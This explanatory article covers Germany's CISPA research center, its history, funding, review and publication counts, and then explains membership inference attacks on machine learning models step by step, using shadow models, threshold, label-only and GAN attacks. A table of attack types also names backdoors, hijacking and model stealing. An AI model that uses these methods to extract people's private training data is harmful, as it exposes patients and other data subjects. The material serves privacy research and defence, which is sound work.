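# CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security: research on attacks against machine learning

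## What is CISPA, and how do security researchers study machine learning?

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is a German national research center for cybersecurity, privacy and trustworthy AI. "Trustworthy AI" is a European term for artificial intelligence (AI) that is secure, private, robust, fair and explainable. CISPA has its headquarters in Saarbrücken, the capital of the state of Saarland, near the French border. Many of its researchers work in the neighbouring town of St. Ingbert, where the center plans a new campus, and it also has groups in Hannover and Dortmund. The federal government provides most of its funding. Many of its more than 40 research groups work on cryptography, web security or mobile phones. Several study how an attacker could extract private data from a machine learning model, or copy, corrupt or misuse the model, and how to prevent such attacks.

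### From university project to national center

CISPA began in 2011 as the Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability, a competence center at Saarland University that the federal government funded as a project. It became a permanent institution by joining the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation. The association's member centers have long-term public funding and work on subjects such as energy, health and space travel.

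The first announcement came in February 2017. On 13 December 2017, representatives of the Helmholtz Association, the federal research ministry and the state of Saarland signed the founding documents with Michael Backes, the founding director, according to *We · are · founded!*, a notice on CISPA's website (Ruffing, 2017). The new body was an interim company with "i.G." in its name, short for *in Gründung* ("in formation"). It passed a scientific evaluation in spring 2018 (Helmholtz Association, 2018). The existing Helmholtz centers voted to admit it on 11 September 2018 (Ruffing, 2018, *Helmholtz Center for Information Security (CISPA)*), and membership took effect on 1 January 2019.

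CISPA's website says the center joined the Helmholtz Association in 2017 and became a full member in 2019, while the association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center* gives only January 2019. The 2017 date fits only the interim company, so 2019 is safer to use. About 200 people worked at the center then, and the association expected up to 800 by 2026.

Saarbrücken already had a cluster of computer science institutes. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence dates from 1988, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics from 1990 and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems from 2004. Like CISPA, they are legally independent of Saarland University, but their senior researchers belong to its computer science department, and people move easily between the institutes. Since 2021 the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency, has also run a campus branch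 whose main tasks include the security of AI systems.

### The groups that work on machine learning

The head of a new CISPA group gets base funding for three full-time researchers and has five years to earn tenure, according to CISPA's job advertisement *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027*.

Backes came from cryptography and the mathematical analysis of security protocols, and later turned to the privacy of machine learning. In 2017 he hired Yang Zhang as a postdoctoral researcher. CISPA says Zhang led a research group from 2019, joined the faculty in 2020 and now has tenure. His group uses machine learning to find privacy risks in data such as social network or biomedical records, and also looks for privacy risks in the models themselves, according to CISPA's *Research Group Yang Zhang*. Zhang now concentrates on large language models, the systems behind chatbots,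 and also does some work on hateful memes and misinformation.

Mario Fritz moved the shortest distance to join CISPA. According to CISPA, he led a group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics until 2018 and now coordinates the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded research network. He also lists several medical projects, including PriSyn, which aims to produce synthetic health data with strong privacy guarantees.

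Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic joined the faculty in September 2023 and founded the SprintML lab, whose name, according to CISPA, is short for secure, private, robust, interpretable and trustworthy machine learning. Boenisch won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council in 2025, and Dziedzic won one in 2026. His is worth about 1.5 million euros over five years and funds work on where the data in generative AI come from and where they go, according to *ERC Starting Grant für Adam Dziedzic* (2026), a notice from the German science news service idw. Lea Schönherr, who wrote her doctorate on robust speech recognition, joined in October 2022. Her group attacks systems in real use through audio, speech and text, and CISPA's *Research Group Schönherr* also mentions countermeasures against deepfakes.

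These groups overlap. Backes, Fritz and Yang Zhang all co-wrote *ML-Doctor*, a 2021 assessment of attacks that infer something about a model's training data. Backes supervises and Yang Zhang advises the doctoral student Minxing Zhang, who does his research at CISPA and will receive his degree from Saarland University.

Of the six group heads, only Backes had left by late 2026. He left in September after a special audit of the center, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026). Dziedzic was on the faculty in mid-November, Boenisch taught with him through the summer, and the center's pages for Zhang, Fritz and Schönherr list papers from 2026. Turnover is much higher among the younger researchers, who write many of the papers. From Yang Zhang's group, Zheng Li became a full professor at Shandong University and Zeyang Sha joined Ant Financial, both by January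 2025. Xinlei He, who received his doctorate in 2023, went to the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

### A hospital puts a model online

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, each with a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis. It wants to use these training data to build a program that diagnoses new photographs, and plans to offer it online to family doctors. The program is a machine learning model, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each photograph, the model gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, and these always add up to 1, such as 0.81 for melanoma, 0.15 for a harmless mole and 0.04 for anything else.

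Training means adjusting the parameters until these probabilities fit the known diagnoses. The usual measure of fit is the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. The loss is 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, 0.21 when *p* is 0.81, and 4.6 for a confident mistake, with *p* at 0.01. The training program goes through the photographs repeatedly, each time changing the parameters slightly to lower the average loss.

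If training goes on long enough, a large model will learn incidental details of individual photographs, such as a ruler at the edge or a hair across the lesion, as well as the features that melanomas share. Learning these incidental details is called overfitting. The hospital can detect it by keeping some photographs out of the training and testing the model on them. If the model gets 99% of the training photographs right and 88% of the others, the gap of 11 percentage points is a measure of the overfitting.

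That gap is a quality problem for the hospital, but it also gives an attacker information. The loss on a photograph from the training set tends to be lower than on a comparable new one, and anyone who knows the right diagnosis can compute the loss from the probabilities on the screen. Generative models, which produce text or images instead of a diagnosis, can leak training data far more directly. According to idw, they sometimes reproduce single training examples almost word for word or pixel for pixel.

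How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. A family doctor with an account has black-box access and can upload photographs and read the probabilities, but can't see the parameters. A dishonest contractor who steals the parameter file has white-box access and can follow every step of the calculation and work out exactly how a change to the input would change the result. The website might also restrict access further by showing only the most likely diagnosis or limiting the number of uploads per day.

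An attack that needs only black-box access is more worrying than one that needs white-box access, because any customer could attempt it. A defence is more convincing if it holds against an attacker with white-box access. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Meta did with its Llama language models, everyone has white-box access from the first day.

### Attack first, defend second

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what they want. In one threat model for the hospital, the attacker might be an insurer with an ordinary account and 1,000 uploads a day, who wants to know whether a certain person's photograph was in the training data. If all the training photographs came from the hospital's cancer clinic, learning that it was would reveal that the person was a patient there. In another, the attacker is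 a company that supplies a tenth of the training photographs and can put whatever it likes into them. The same machine learning model may resist the insurer's attack but not the supplier's, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the attacker.

The researchers then build the attack themselves. *Know your enemy*, a profile of Schönherr on CISPA's website (Theobald, 2023), describes how she puts herself in the attacker's place and tries everything to outsmart the system. CISPA's announcement of her appointment describes developing secure models as the second step. Her work on speech shows how studying attacks can lead to defenses. An adversarial example is an input with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a model to produce a wrong result. In speech recognition, such changes can hide a command in a harmless-sounding radio or television commercial. This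 weakness comes from a mismatch between what people hear and what the software processes, and Schönherr proposes using knowledge of human hearing to make the software harder to fool.

After running an attack, researchers measure how well it worked. The graded exercises in the lecture that Boenisch and Dziedzic gave in summer 2026 are small versions of this research. CISPA (2026) describes four of them, for teams of two, with a leaderboard. In the first, students received a model and a list of data points and had to decide whether each point was in the training data. If half the points are members, random guessing is right half the time, so only the margin above 50% counts as a leak. The second exercise was to detect stolen models. The third was to train a model that withstands the teachers' adversarial examples. The course plan also made accuracy on ordinary inputs part of the goal, since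 a diagnosis model that resists every manipulation but gets ordinary patients wrong is useless.

The fourth exercise was to forge a watermark, a signal that a developer deliberately places in generated media so that others can recognise it later. This meant attacking a defence, the step that outsiders most often forget. Attackers who hear of a defence will change tactics, so testing it only against last year's attack reveals little about how well it will hold up. Suppose the hospital rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth to hide small differences in loss. The insurer's first attack fails, but an insurer who knows about the rounding can send many slightly altered versions of one photograph and watch where the rounded figure jumps. If this recovers the hidden differences, the rounding has only slowed the attack.

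Attacking a model can prove that it has a weakness, but not that it is secure, because a different attack might succeed. Some researchers therefore look for guarantees that hold against any attacker. Boenisch has worked mainly on differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. In 2023 she said that, on the evidence she had, training with such guarantees tended to harm robustness and fairness, and that privacy in practice lagged behind the theory. She also objects that many privacy schemes set one level of protection for a whole group, such as all the patients in a hospital, although patients differ in how much protection they want.

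### Privacy, security and safety

Yang Zhang teaches his own lecture course, and CISPA's *Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* divides the subject into seven entries under three headings. For the hospital, these entries list what an attacker might want.

| Heading in the course | Attack | What the attacker wants from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Membership inference | To learn whether a given patient's photograph was in the training data |
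| Privacy | Dataset reconstruction | To recover the photographs, or something close to them |
| Privacy | Attribute inference | To learn a further fact about a patient, such as age or ethnic origin |
| Security | Backdoor | To make the model call any lesion harmless when a chosen mark, the trigger, is in the picture |
| Security | Model stealing | To train a copy from the model's answers and sell it, without paying for 10,000 laboratory diagnoses |
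| Safety | Hijacking | To make the model do a job that the hospital never intended, at the hospital's expense |
| Safety | Toxicity | To obtain hateful or harmful text, which is possible only if the hospital adds a chatbot |

The headings roughly correspond to who is harmed. Privacy attacks harm the people whose data was used for training, security attacks harm the model's owner, and "safety" covers harmful output and uses the owner did not intend. But a backdoor that makes the model classify a melanoma as harmless could kill a patient, and it is still classed as a security attack, presumably because an intruder has tampered with the system.

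The same three words appear across the center, in Zhang's official profile and in Fritz's description of his aims, but researchers there also divide the field in other ways. Zhang's outline has no entry for adversarial examples, which are Schönherr's starting point. Boenisch and Dziedzic teach adversarial examples under robustness and model stealing under "model confidentiality", and they treat fairness and explainability as separate topics.

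## Who pays for CISPA, and what does it publish?

German taxpayers finance most of CISPA's work, through two governments that also own the center.

### A company with two owners

CISPA is a *gGmbH*, a non-profit limited company, whose shareholders are the Federal Republic of Germany and the Saarland. The federal government provides 90% of the funding and the Saarland 10%, according to *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions that Green members of parliament put to the government. This split, which Helmholtz centers generally have, applies to base funding, the yearly money for posts, equipment and running costs that a center receives without applying for each project.

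Two managing directors run the company. In July 2026 they were still formally Backes, who was responsible for the science, and Kevin Streit. A supervisory board that includes ministry officials oversees them. The center also has a scientific advisory board and undergoes an annual check on how it has spent its grants. In 2026 the two governments widened their powers over the company, according to the Wiarda-Newsletter's *Sparstreit in Hamburg, CISPA nach dem Gutachten, Bildung im OECD-Check* (2026).

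CISPA's staff also talk about its interests with ministry officials who represent the federal shareholder or sit on the supervisory board, so the center has an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). CISPA reported spending 450,000 to 460,000 euros on this work in 2025 and using the equivalent of one full-time post. The entry is useful to outsiders mainly because CISPA also had to list its public grants there.

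| Source of public grants in 2025 | Million euros | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 53.2 | Base funding and federal projects together |
| Saarland | 12.5 | Base funding |
| European Union | 4.2 | 22 projects |
| German Research Foundation | 1.2 | 19 projects |
| Lower Saxony, the state around Hannover | 0.9 | Project funding |
| Helmholtz Association | 0.4 | 13 projects |
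| European Space Agency | under 0.1 | A study of decoy systems that lure attackers of satellites |

These grants add up to about 72.5 million euros, and the two owners paid 91% of that. Total spending may differ, since a company can also have contract income or money left over from earlier years. The center is still growing. The May 2026 version of the Lobbyregister entry lists a federal contribution of about 48.7 million euros for 2024, 9% more than the year before.

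Besides base funding, the federal figure includes Fritz's PriSyn project on synthetic health data, a cybersecurity center that CISPA runs with Stanford University, and an incubator for security start-ups. NetBird, one of the companies CISPA has supported, raised 8.5 million euros from private investors in January 2026, according to CISPA.

The Saarland paid 12.5 million euros, much more than a tenth of the total. Even if the whole federal sum were base funding and made up 90% of the total, the Saarland's 10% would be only 5.9 million euros. So at least 6.6 million euros came on top of the normal split, and CISPA gives no reason in its entry. The extra money may be for building costs, since the state is paying for a new campus, but that is a guess.

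### Seven-year funding and the 2025 review

The Helmholtz Association distributes base funding through a system it calls "programme-oriented funding". The current funding period runs from 2021 to the end of 2027. Before each new period, international experts review the research that each center has done. The centers then propose research programmes for the new period, and these plans go through a second review. The association's senate uses the results to recommend how much money each programme should get, and the federal and state governments provide the money.

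This funding appeals to researchers because it does not depend on next year's results. A group can spend two years on an attack that turns out not to work and still pay its doctoral students. But a funder's poor decision can last a long time, which makes the reviews important.

An international panel visited Saarbrücken from 4 to 6 June 2025 to review CISPA. According to Theobald (2025), in *CISPA Rated „Outstanding!“ in All Categories by International Review Panel*, its members included researchers from Cornell University, ETH Zurich, KU Leuven and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They had a written report from the center, and during the visit they heard presentations and questioned staff. They reviewed CISPA's research, as well as its support for young scientists, gender equality, cooperation with other institutions and transfer of results to business.

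The panel graded each of CISPA's six research areas on three criteria (scientific achievements and their impact, originality, and international standing) and gave all 18 grades as "outstanding", the highest on the Helmholtz scale. It gave the same grade to the center's new flagship initiative on trustworthy AI, which it assessed separately because the initiative has its own federal funding. That would account for the 19 top grades CISPA later advertised. An interim review in 2022 had also gone well, but this was CISPA's first full review.

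The result is good evidence that leading security researchers abroad respect CISPA. The Helmholtz Association chose the panel, and several panel members work at universities that compete with CISPA for staff. The grades are much less useful for comparing CISPA's six areas. If all six are outstanding on all three points, readers can't tell whether the work on machine learning is stronger than the work on cryptography. Theobald, who works in CISPA's communications department, also reported little of the panel's reasoning beyond its view that the center has globally unique conditions for studying trustworthy AI.

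### The promised 45 million euros

A year later, on 2 June 2026, *Major funding decision* (Klöckner, 2026) reported that the federal research ministry and the Saarland had jointly decided to give CISPA about 45 million euros more a year. The review seems to have helped. Klöckner, who works in the center's communications department, named CISPA's scientific development as a key reason and pointed to the 19 top grades.

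The decision was for a single permanent increase in annual funding, though the headline's promise of growth "by around 45 million euros annually" is easy to misread as a further 45 million every year. The two owners together paid 65.7 million euros in 2025, so another 45 million would raise their contribution by more than two thirds. If they shared the increase in the usual way, the federal government would pay 40.5 million euros and the Saarland 4.5 million.

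This money would start in 2029/30, and only if it became part of the Helmholtz Association's regular funding. On 22 June, less than three weeks after the announcement, the shareholders ordered a special audit of CISPA's ties with China and suspended Backes from his duties.

In August, Asar and other Greens objected that the ministry had raised the prospect of more funding before dealing with open questions about espionage. They asked whether the ministry had known on 2 June that, according to press reports, the security agencies still had fundamental doubts about the center. In November, the government classified part of its answers to a Green inquiry about its own role as a shareholder, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026).

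It is unclear whether the promise still stands after the affair. The condition that Klöckner described gives both governments an easy way to delay or reduce the money, and they have several years to do so. For now, it would be a mistake to count the 45 million euros as part of CISPA's budget.

### The campus in St. Ingbert

Backes and Anke Rehlinger, the Saarland's head of government, were among those who laid the foundation stone for CISPA's new campus in St. Ingbert on 30 April 2026. The main building will be a six-storey ring with about 28,000 square metres of floor space and will house groups that now work at several places in the Saarland. *Foundation Stone Laid for CISPA Research Campus in St. Ingbert* (Klöckner, 2026) gives the end of 2028 as the completion date.

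CISPA had 725 employees at that point; the Helmholtz Association had expected 800 by 2026. The new building has room for more than 1,000. CISPA expects more than 1,600 people to work on the campus eventually, including those at start-ups and other companies in the neighbouring space.

Saarland is providing up to 350 million euros for the construction, 28 times its 2025 grants to the center. The money comes from the state's Transformation Fund, set up to help its economy move away from older industries. Rehlinger defended the project mainly as a way to attract skilled people and create good jobs. The federal government pays most of the running costs, but the 90/10 split is misleading about who has the most at stake, because the small state has tied a good deal of its economic policy to the center's growth.

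If CISPA does not receive the increase of 45 million euros, the campus may be larger than it needs. Growing to more than 1,000 employees would add at least 275 salaries. Public grants in 2025 came to roughly 100,000 euros per current employee, and at that rate the additional staff would cost about 27.5 million euros a year.

### What base funding means for one researcher

CISPA's current advertisement for group leaders in trustworthy AI, which closes on 3 January 2027, shows how the base funding is spent. A successful applicant gets three research posts for the full five years and a budget for expenses. The salary starts at about 6,800 euros a month before tax. The group leader teaches one course per semester, on a subject of their choice, and doesn't need to speak German.

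Three posts for five years provide 15 years of research, enough for about three doctoral students, since a doctorate in computer science in Germany often takes four or five years. If each post costs the employer 80,000 euros a year, a plausible figure for a junior researcher, the package is worth 1.2 million euros before expenses. That is not far below the 1.5 million euro grant that Dziedzic won from the European Research Council, the EU body that funds individual scientists. The three posts come with the job, but Dziedzic had to compete for the grant with researchers from all over Europe.

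The center reviews the group leader in the fifth year. If the result is good, the position becomes permanent and equivalent to a full professorship. If not, the contract runs for one more year so the person can look for other work. Parents can postpone the review by a year.

New group leaders still have to apply for grants despite their base funding, because CISPA considers the ability to win outside money when it decides on tenure, along with research, group leadership and service to the scientific community. A young researcher with three secure posts can withstand a rejected application, but never applying would weaken their case for tenure.

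Recent appointments suggest that more of this money is going to machine learning. Between January and March 2026, CISPA introduced four new group leaders on its website. Adam Kortylewski works on machine learning and computer vision, and Thorsten Eisenhofer studies the security of whole systems that contain machine learning models. The other two specialise in finding software bugs and in the design of social media.

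### Money that researchers have to compete for

At least 6.8 million euros (9%) of the 2025 grants was for individual projects. The true share is higher, because the 53.2 million euros also includes federal projects. The EU was the largest outside source. Its 22 projects included Privacy4FMs, SPARSE_ML and ELSA, the network on secure and safe AI that Fritz coordinates.

ELSA's successor, the European Lighthouse for Secure and Safe Intelligent Systems (ELSIS), has a different funder, the German research ministry. Fritz also coordinates this network, which includes more than 40 European research institutions and companies. Its research has three parts: systems that withstand faults and attacks; privacy and training models without collecting all the data in one place; and human oversight and governance.

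CISPA's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Research Landscape Mapping, Retrieval Systems & Trustworthy AI* describes two of ELSIS's practical tasks. The network will maintain 14 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods on the same data, in fields such as self-driving cars, health, robotics and large language models. It will also use AI to map who in Europe works on secure and trustworthy AI, drawing on databases of publications, patents and EU projects. The team is to check the results against hand-compiled lists, update the map at least twice a year and publish an annual report on gaps in the research.

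The change from ELSA to ELSIS makes a European network dependent on one national ministry, which already provides most of CISPA's base funding. This gives the network a funder with a long-term interest in it, but a dispute between CISPA and the German government could now affect partners in other countries.

Companies contribute very little. CISPA reported gifts of 450,000 to 460,000 euros for 2025, less than 1% of what it received in public grants. Apple gave more than 310,000 euros of that as part of a cooperation, and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an American industry consortium, gave just over 100,000. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, donated between 20,000 and 30,000 euros for research, without conditions. These sums are too small to raise serious concern about a conflict of interest among researchers who attack commercial AI systems.

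Many groups that work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, are funded very differently from CISPA. Large AI companies employ some of these researchers directly. Outside the companies, much of the funding has come from a few philanthropic donors, above all Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2021 it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, about 11.4 million dollars over five years. In 2022 it gave Redwood Research, a non-profit also in Berkeley, 10.7 million dollars for 18 months.

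These are generous grants for small organisations. Redwood's came to about 7 million dollars a year, more than CISPA reported from the EU and the German Research Foundation combined in 2025. But the grants end on a fixed date, and a group that can't renew may have to lay off staff. A donor can also act much faster than a ministry. Open Philanthropy could decide that alignment mattered and fund it within months, while CISPA must wait until at least 2029 for an increase its owners announced in 2026.

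CISPA, like the alignment groups, depends on its funders. It gets nine tenths of its grants from two governments, and in June 2026 those governments removed its director from his work within days of a newspaper report. The main difference is that the alignment donors pay specifically for work on the risks of advanced AI, while CISPA's owners pay for cybersecurity in general. Anyone at CISPA who wants to study those risks therefore shares the base funding with colleagues who work on web browsers, processors and encryption.

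### How many papers, and where?

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review complete papers and reject most of them. Security has four leading ones:

- the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P)
- the USENIX Security Symposium
- the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS)
- the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS)

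The center's own figures for the latest round of conferences look like this.

| Field | Conference | Papers from CISPA |
|---|---|---|
| Security | ACM CCS 2026 | 27 |
| Security | IEEE S&P 2026 | 14 |
| Security | USENIX Security 2026 | 13 |
| Security | NDSS 2026 | 9 |
| Machine learning | ICLR 2026 | 20 |
| Machine learning | NeurIPS 2025 | 17 |
| Machine learning | ICML 2026 | 16 |
| Cryptography | Crypto 2026 | 6 |
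| Cryptography | Eurocrypt 2026 | 6 |

Of these 128 papers, 63 appeared at the four security conferences and 53 (41%) at the three main machine learning conferences, a high proportion for an information security center.

The 41% is only a rough guide to how much CISPA works on attacks against machine learning. Many papers on that subject appear at security conferences, as *ML-Doctor* did at USENIX Security. A paper at ICML may also be about recognising objects in pictures and have nothing to do with attackers. The list leaves out smaller conferences and workshops. To get a proper figure, someone would have to read the abstracts and sort them by subject.

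Over a longer period, CISPA counts 1,291 conference papers. It lists 705 of them (55%) as A*, the top grade in a widely used ranking of computer science conferences. It also counts 373 papers at the six leading conferences for security, privacy and cryptography, presumably the four security conferences plus Crypto and Eurocrypt. The center gives no starting date for these totals, so they can't be converted into papers per year.

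### What a place in CSRankings means

CISPA describes itself as the world's leading research center for cybersecurity. It cites CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science institutions by their publications, where it says it is first in the world in computer security. CISPA doesn't say which years this ranking covers, and the claim isn't meaningful without them. Visitors to CSRankings choose the years and research areas, so an institution can be first over ten years but third over the last two.

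Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, created CSRankings as an alternative to rankings based on reputation surveys. Each paper at a selected conference is worth one point, split equally among its authors, and an institution receives the shares of its faculty members. Doctoral students and postdocs who are co-authors also count in the split, which reduces the faculty members' shares, but no institution receives credit for the students' and postdocs' shares.

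If two CISPA group leaders, two of their doctoral students and a professor in Zurich write a paper together, each author's share is 0.2 points. CISPA gets 0.4 points for its two group leaders, the university in Zurich gets 0.2, and the doctoral students' 0.4 is not counted. In an ordinary count, each institution would probably list the paper as one full paper. Dividing the point stops an institution from rising in the table just by adding its name to many joint projects.

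CSRankings does not correct for size, because it adds up the points of all faculty members without dividing by their number. A center with 40 group leaders who each earn two points a year would score 80, while a university department with eight faculty members who each earn four would score 32, although the people in the department are twice as productive. CISPA has more than 40 groups, most of its research is on security, and its group leaders have little teaching and three funded posts each. A university usually has to spread its professors over all of computer science. These differences make it very likely that CISPA ranks near the top.

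Hiring also affects CISPA's CSRankings score. CSRankings credits researchers' earlier papers to their present employer, so the security papers Fritz wrote at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics now count toward CISPA's score. If Backes became a professor at another listed institution, his many papers would count there instead, and CISPA's score could fall even if the remaining researchers' work didn't change.

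A high ranking is still evidence that an institution has many competent researchers, because the reviewers at these conferences are demanding. But a paper that nobody reads adds as many points as one that changes how engineers build their products.

Judging the influence of research requires looking at what happened after publication. According to CISPA, Google's Android 16 has new protections against phone theft that draw partly on research by the center's Maximilian Golla. In March 2026 the center reported that Cas Cremers and three colleagues from Switzerland and France had won the Levchin Prize for the Tamarin Prover, a free program that checks whether cryptographic protocols are secure. Neither achievement adds to a CSRankings score beyond the original papers, and neither involves machine learning. The influence of the attacks on models can be judged by whether other researchers could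 repeat them and whether developers changed their systems in response.

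## Can an outsider tell whether a record was used to train a model?

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a photograph of one person's skin. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's patient records, an insurer could use membership inference to learn that someone was a patient there. People also have legitimate reasons to ask whether a record was used. For example, a novelist may suspect that a company trained a language model on her books without permission.

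Any useful model reveals something about people in general. If the hospital's model reflects a link between fair skin and melanoma, anyone can apply that link to a fair-skinned stranger, and the hospital can't prevent this without making the model useless. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set this kind of inference aside and asked what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

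### Shadow models

An overfitted model tends to be more confident about its training records than about new ones, but a high probability alone is weak evidence that a record was used in training. If the hospital's model gives a photograph a 0.97 probability of melanoma, the photograph may have been in the training data, or it may just show a typical melanoma. To learn to distinguish these cases, an attacker needs examples already known to be in or out of a model's training data, and the hospital won't supply any.

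Shokri and colleagues, most of them at Cornell, got around this by training "shadow models", which imitate the target but whose training records the attacker knows. The attacker queries each shadow model with its training records and an equal number of other records, and labels the outputs "in" or "out". The attacker then trains an attack model on these labelled outputs to tell the two kinds apart. To test a record, the attacker sends it to the real target and passes the output to the attack model. Each class has its own attack model, because typical probabilities for a melanoma may differ from those for a mole.

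The shadow models need training data that resemble the target's. An attacker may have similar records from elsewhere, or know some statistics about the population. An attacker with neither can make records by starting from a random one and repeatedly changing it, keeping only changes that raise the probability the target assigns to a chosen class. This works for simple records such as lists of purchases, but may fail for high-resolution photographs.

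At the time, Google and Amazon both offered services that trained a model on a customer's data without revealing how. The team had each service build a model from 10,000 shopping records and attacked it using 20 shadow models. Half of the test records were members of the training set. The median precision, the share of records labeled as members that were members, was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default setting. Recall, the share of members that the attack found, was close to 100%. The attack on Google's model was still 90% accurate when the shadow models were trained only on invented records. The attack was more than 70% accurate on records of hospital stays in Texas.

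### Three attackers with less and less to go on

An attack that requires dozens of shadow models and plenty of similar data takes a lot of work. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) removed these requirements one after another. Five of its six authors were at CISPA, including Backes, Fritz and Yang Zhang, and the sixth at the Swiss Data Science Center. They used eight datasets: handwritten digits, two sets of small colour pictures (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes), faces, newsgroup posts, purchases, location check-ins and census records.

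| What the attacker has | How the attack works | Result on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data similar to the training data | One shadow model and one attack model | Precision 95%, recall 95% |
| Only unrelated data, here newsgroup posts | A shadow model for a different task | Precision 94%, recall 93% |
| Only the target's answers | A threshold on the highest probability | Slightly worse, mainly in precision |

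The original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack models, had a precision of 95% and a recall of 94% on the same pictures, so the extra models didn't improve the results. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's design either. Training several kinds of model on the same data and pooling their outputs worked about as well, except against one type of target.

A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts can help attack a model that classifies pictures, because the attack model uses only the three highest probabilities, in descending order, and not the classes they belong to. For a training record, the top value is usually far above the other two, whatever the subject. The transfer failed where two datasets didn't share this pattern, as with the handwritten digits and one version of the purchase data.

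An attacker who sees only the target's answers guesses that a record was used in training if the highest probability in the answer is above some threshold. To choose the threshold, Salem and colleagues sent the target 1,000 inputs of random noise, which were not training records, and set it so that a tenth of them exceeded it. No fixed value, such as 50%, suited all the datasets. They also measured the attack using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random training record gets a higher score than a random record not used in training, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.8 on several datasets.

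The attacks' success depended mostly on overfitting. On the census records, the target was only 2 percentage points more accurate on training data than on new data, and the attack did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 78 points. That target classified only 22% of new pictures correctly, which is too inaccurate to sell, so the 95% comes from an unusually easy target. But the attack with one shadow model also had 90% precision and 89% recall against a model that Google's service had trained on purchase records, and customers of that service had no way to reduce the overfitting.

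Both defences in *ML-Leaks* are therefore meant to reduce overfitting. Dropout switches off a random half of a neural network's connections at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise single records. On CIFAR-100 it cut the attack's precision from 95% to 61%, while the target's accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%. On one version of the purchase data, the target's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Model stacking works for any kind of classifier. Two models learn from separate parts of the data, and a third, trained on another part, combines their answers. Stacking helped on the newsgroup posts, where dropout had not, but it often reduced the target's accuracy more than dropout did.

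The team let the attacker know about the defence and build it into the shadow model, which makes these results more convincing than a test against an unprepared attacker. But neither defence guarantees protection, and on the handwritten digits dropout increased the recall of the simple threshold attack.

### Hiding the probabilities

All these attacks use the model's probabilities, so the hospital might stop showing them and return only the word "melanoma" or "harmless". In *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020), Li and Zhang, both then at CISPA, tested whether that would help. The simplest attack on such a model labels every record that the model classifies correctly as training data, so it can't distinguish a training photograph from a new one that the model also gets right.

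In the "transfer attack", the attacker uses the target model to label data similar to its training data, then trains a shadow model on the labeled data. The labels carry information about membership, so records from the target's training data tend to have a lower loss on the shadow model too, although it was never trained on them. Against the most overfitted of six CIFAR-10 models, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the simple attack.

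Their "boundary attack" needs no data beyond the record itself. It uses known methods for making adversarial examples to measure how much a picture must be altered before its label changes. Training pushes a model's decision boundary away from the training records, so members must be altered more. In the same CIFAR-10 model, the average distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members.

A daily query limit is a weak defence, even though the measurement takes many queries for each record. The attack's success levelled off after about 2,500 queries, but with only 131 it had an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. The insurer with 1,000 uploads a day could therefore test several photographs a day. Most of the other defences Li and Zhang tried also failed, unless the developer restrained the training so heavily that the model became much less accurate.

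### Models that produce pictures

A generative model does not classify records, so an attacker has no prediction about a given record to examine, which seems to make the model safer. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading way to produce realistic images. Three of the four authors were at CISPA, and Ning Yu was at the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. A GAN has two parts: a generator that turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. Both parts improve by being trained against each other.

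The attack assumes that a generator can reproduce its training pictures more closely than others. An attacker who can only collect the generator's output looks for the picture nearest to the one in question and measures the distance. An attacker who can also choose the random numbers fed to the generator searches for those that give the best match. Access to the generator's parameters makes this search faster and more accurate.

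Some pictures, such as a plain face against a plain wall, are easy for any generator to reproduce, so a small distance may not indicate that the picture was used in training. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second GAN on different data and subtracted its distance from the target's. The difference measures how much more closely the target reproduces the picture than the second GAN does. This correction improved the attack in every setting and raised the AUC by 0.2 for one type of model.

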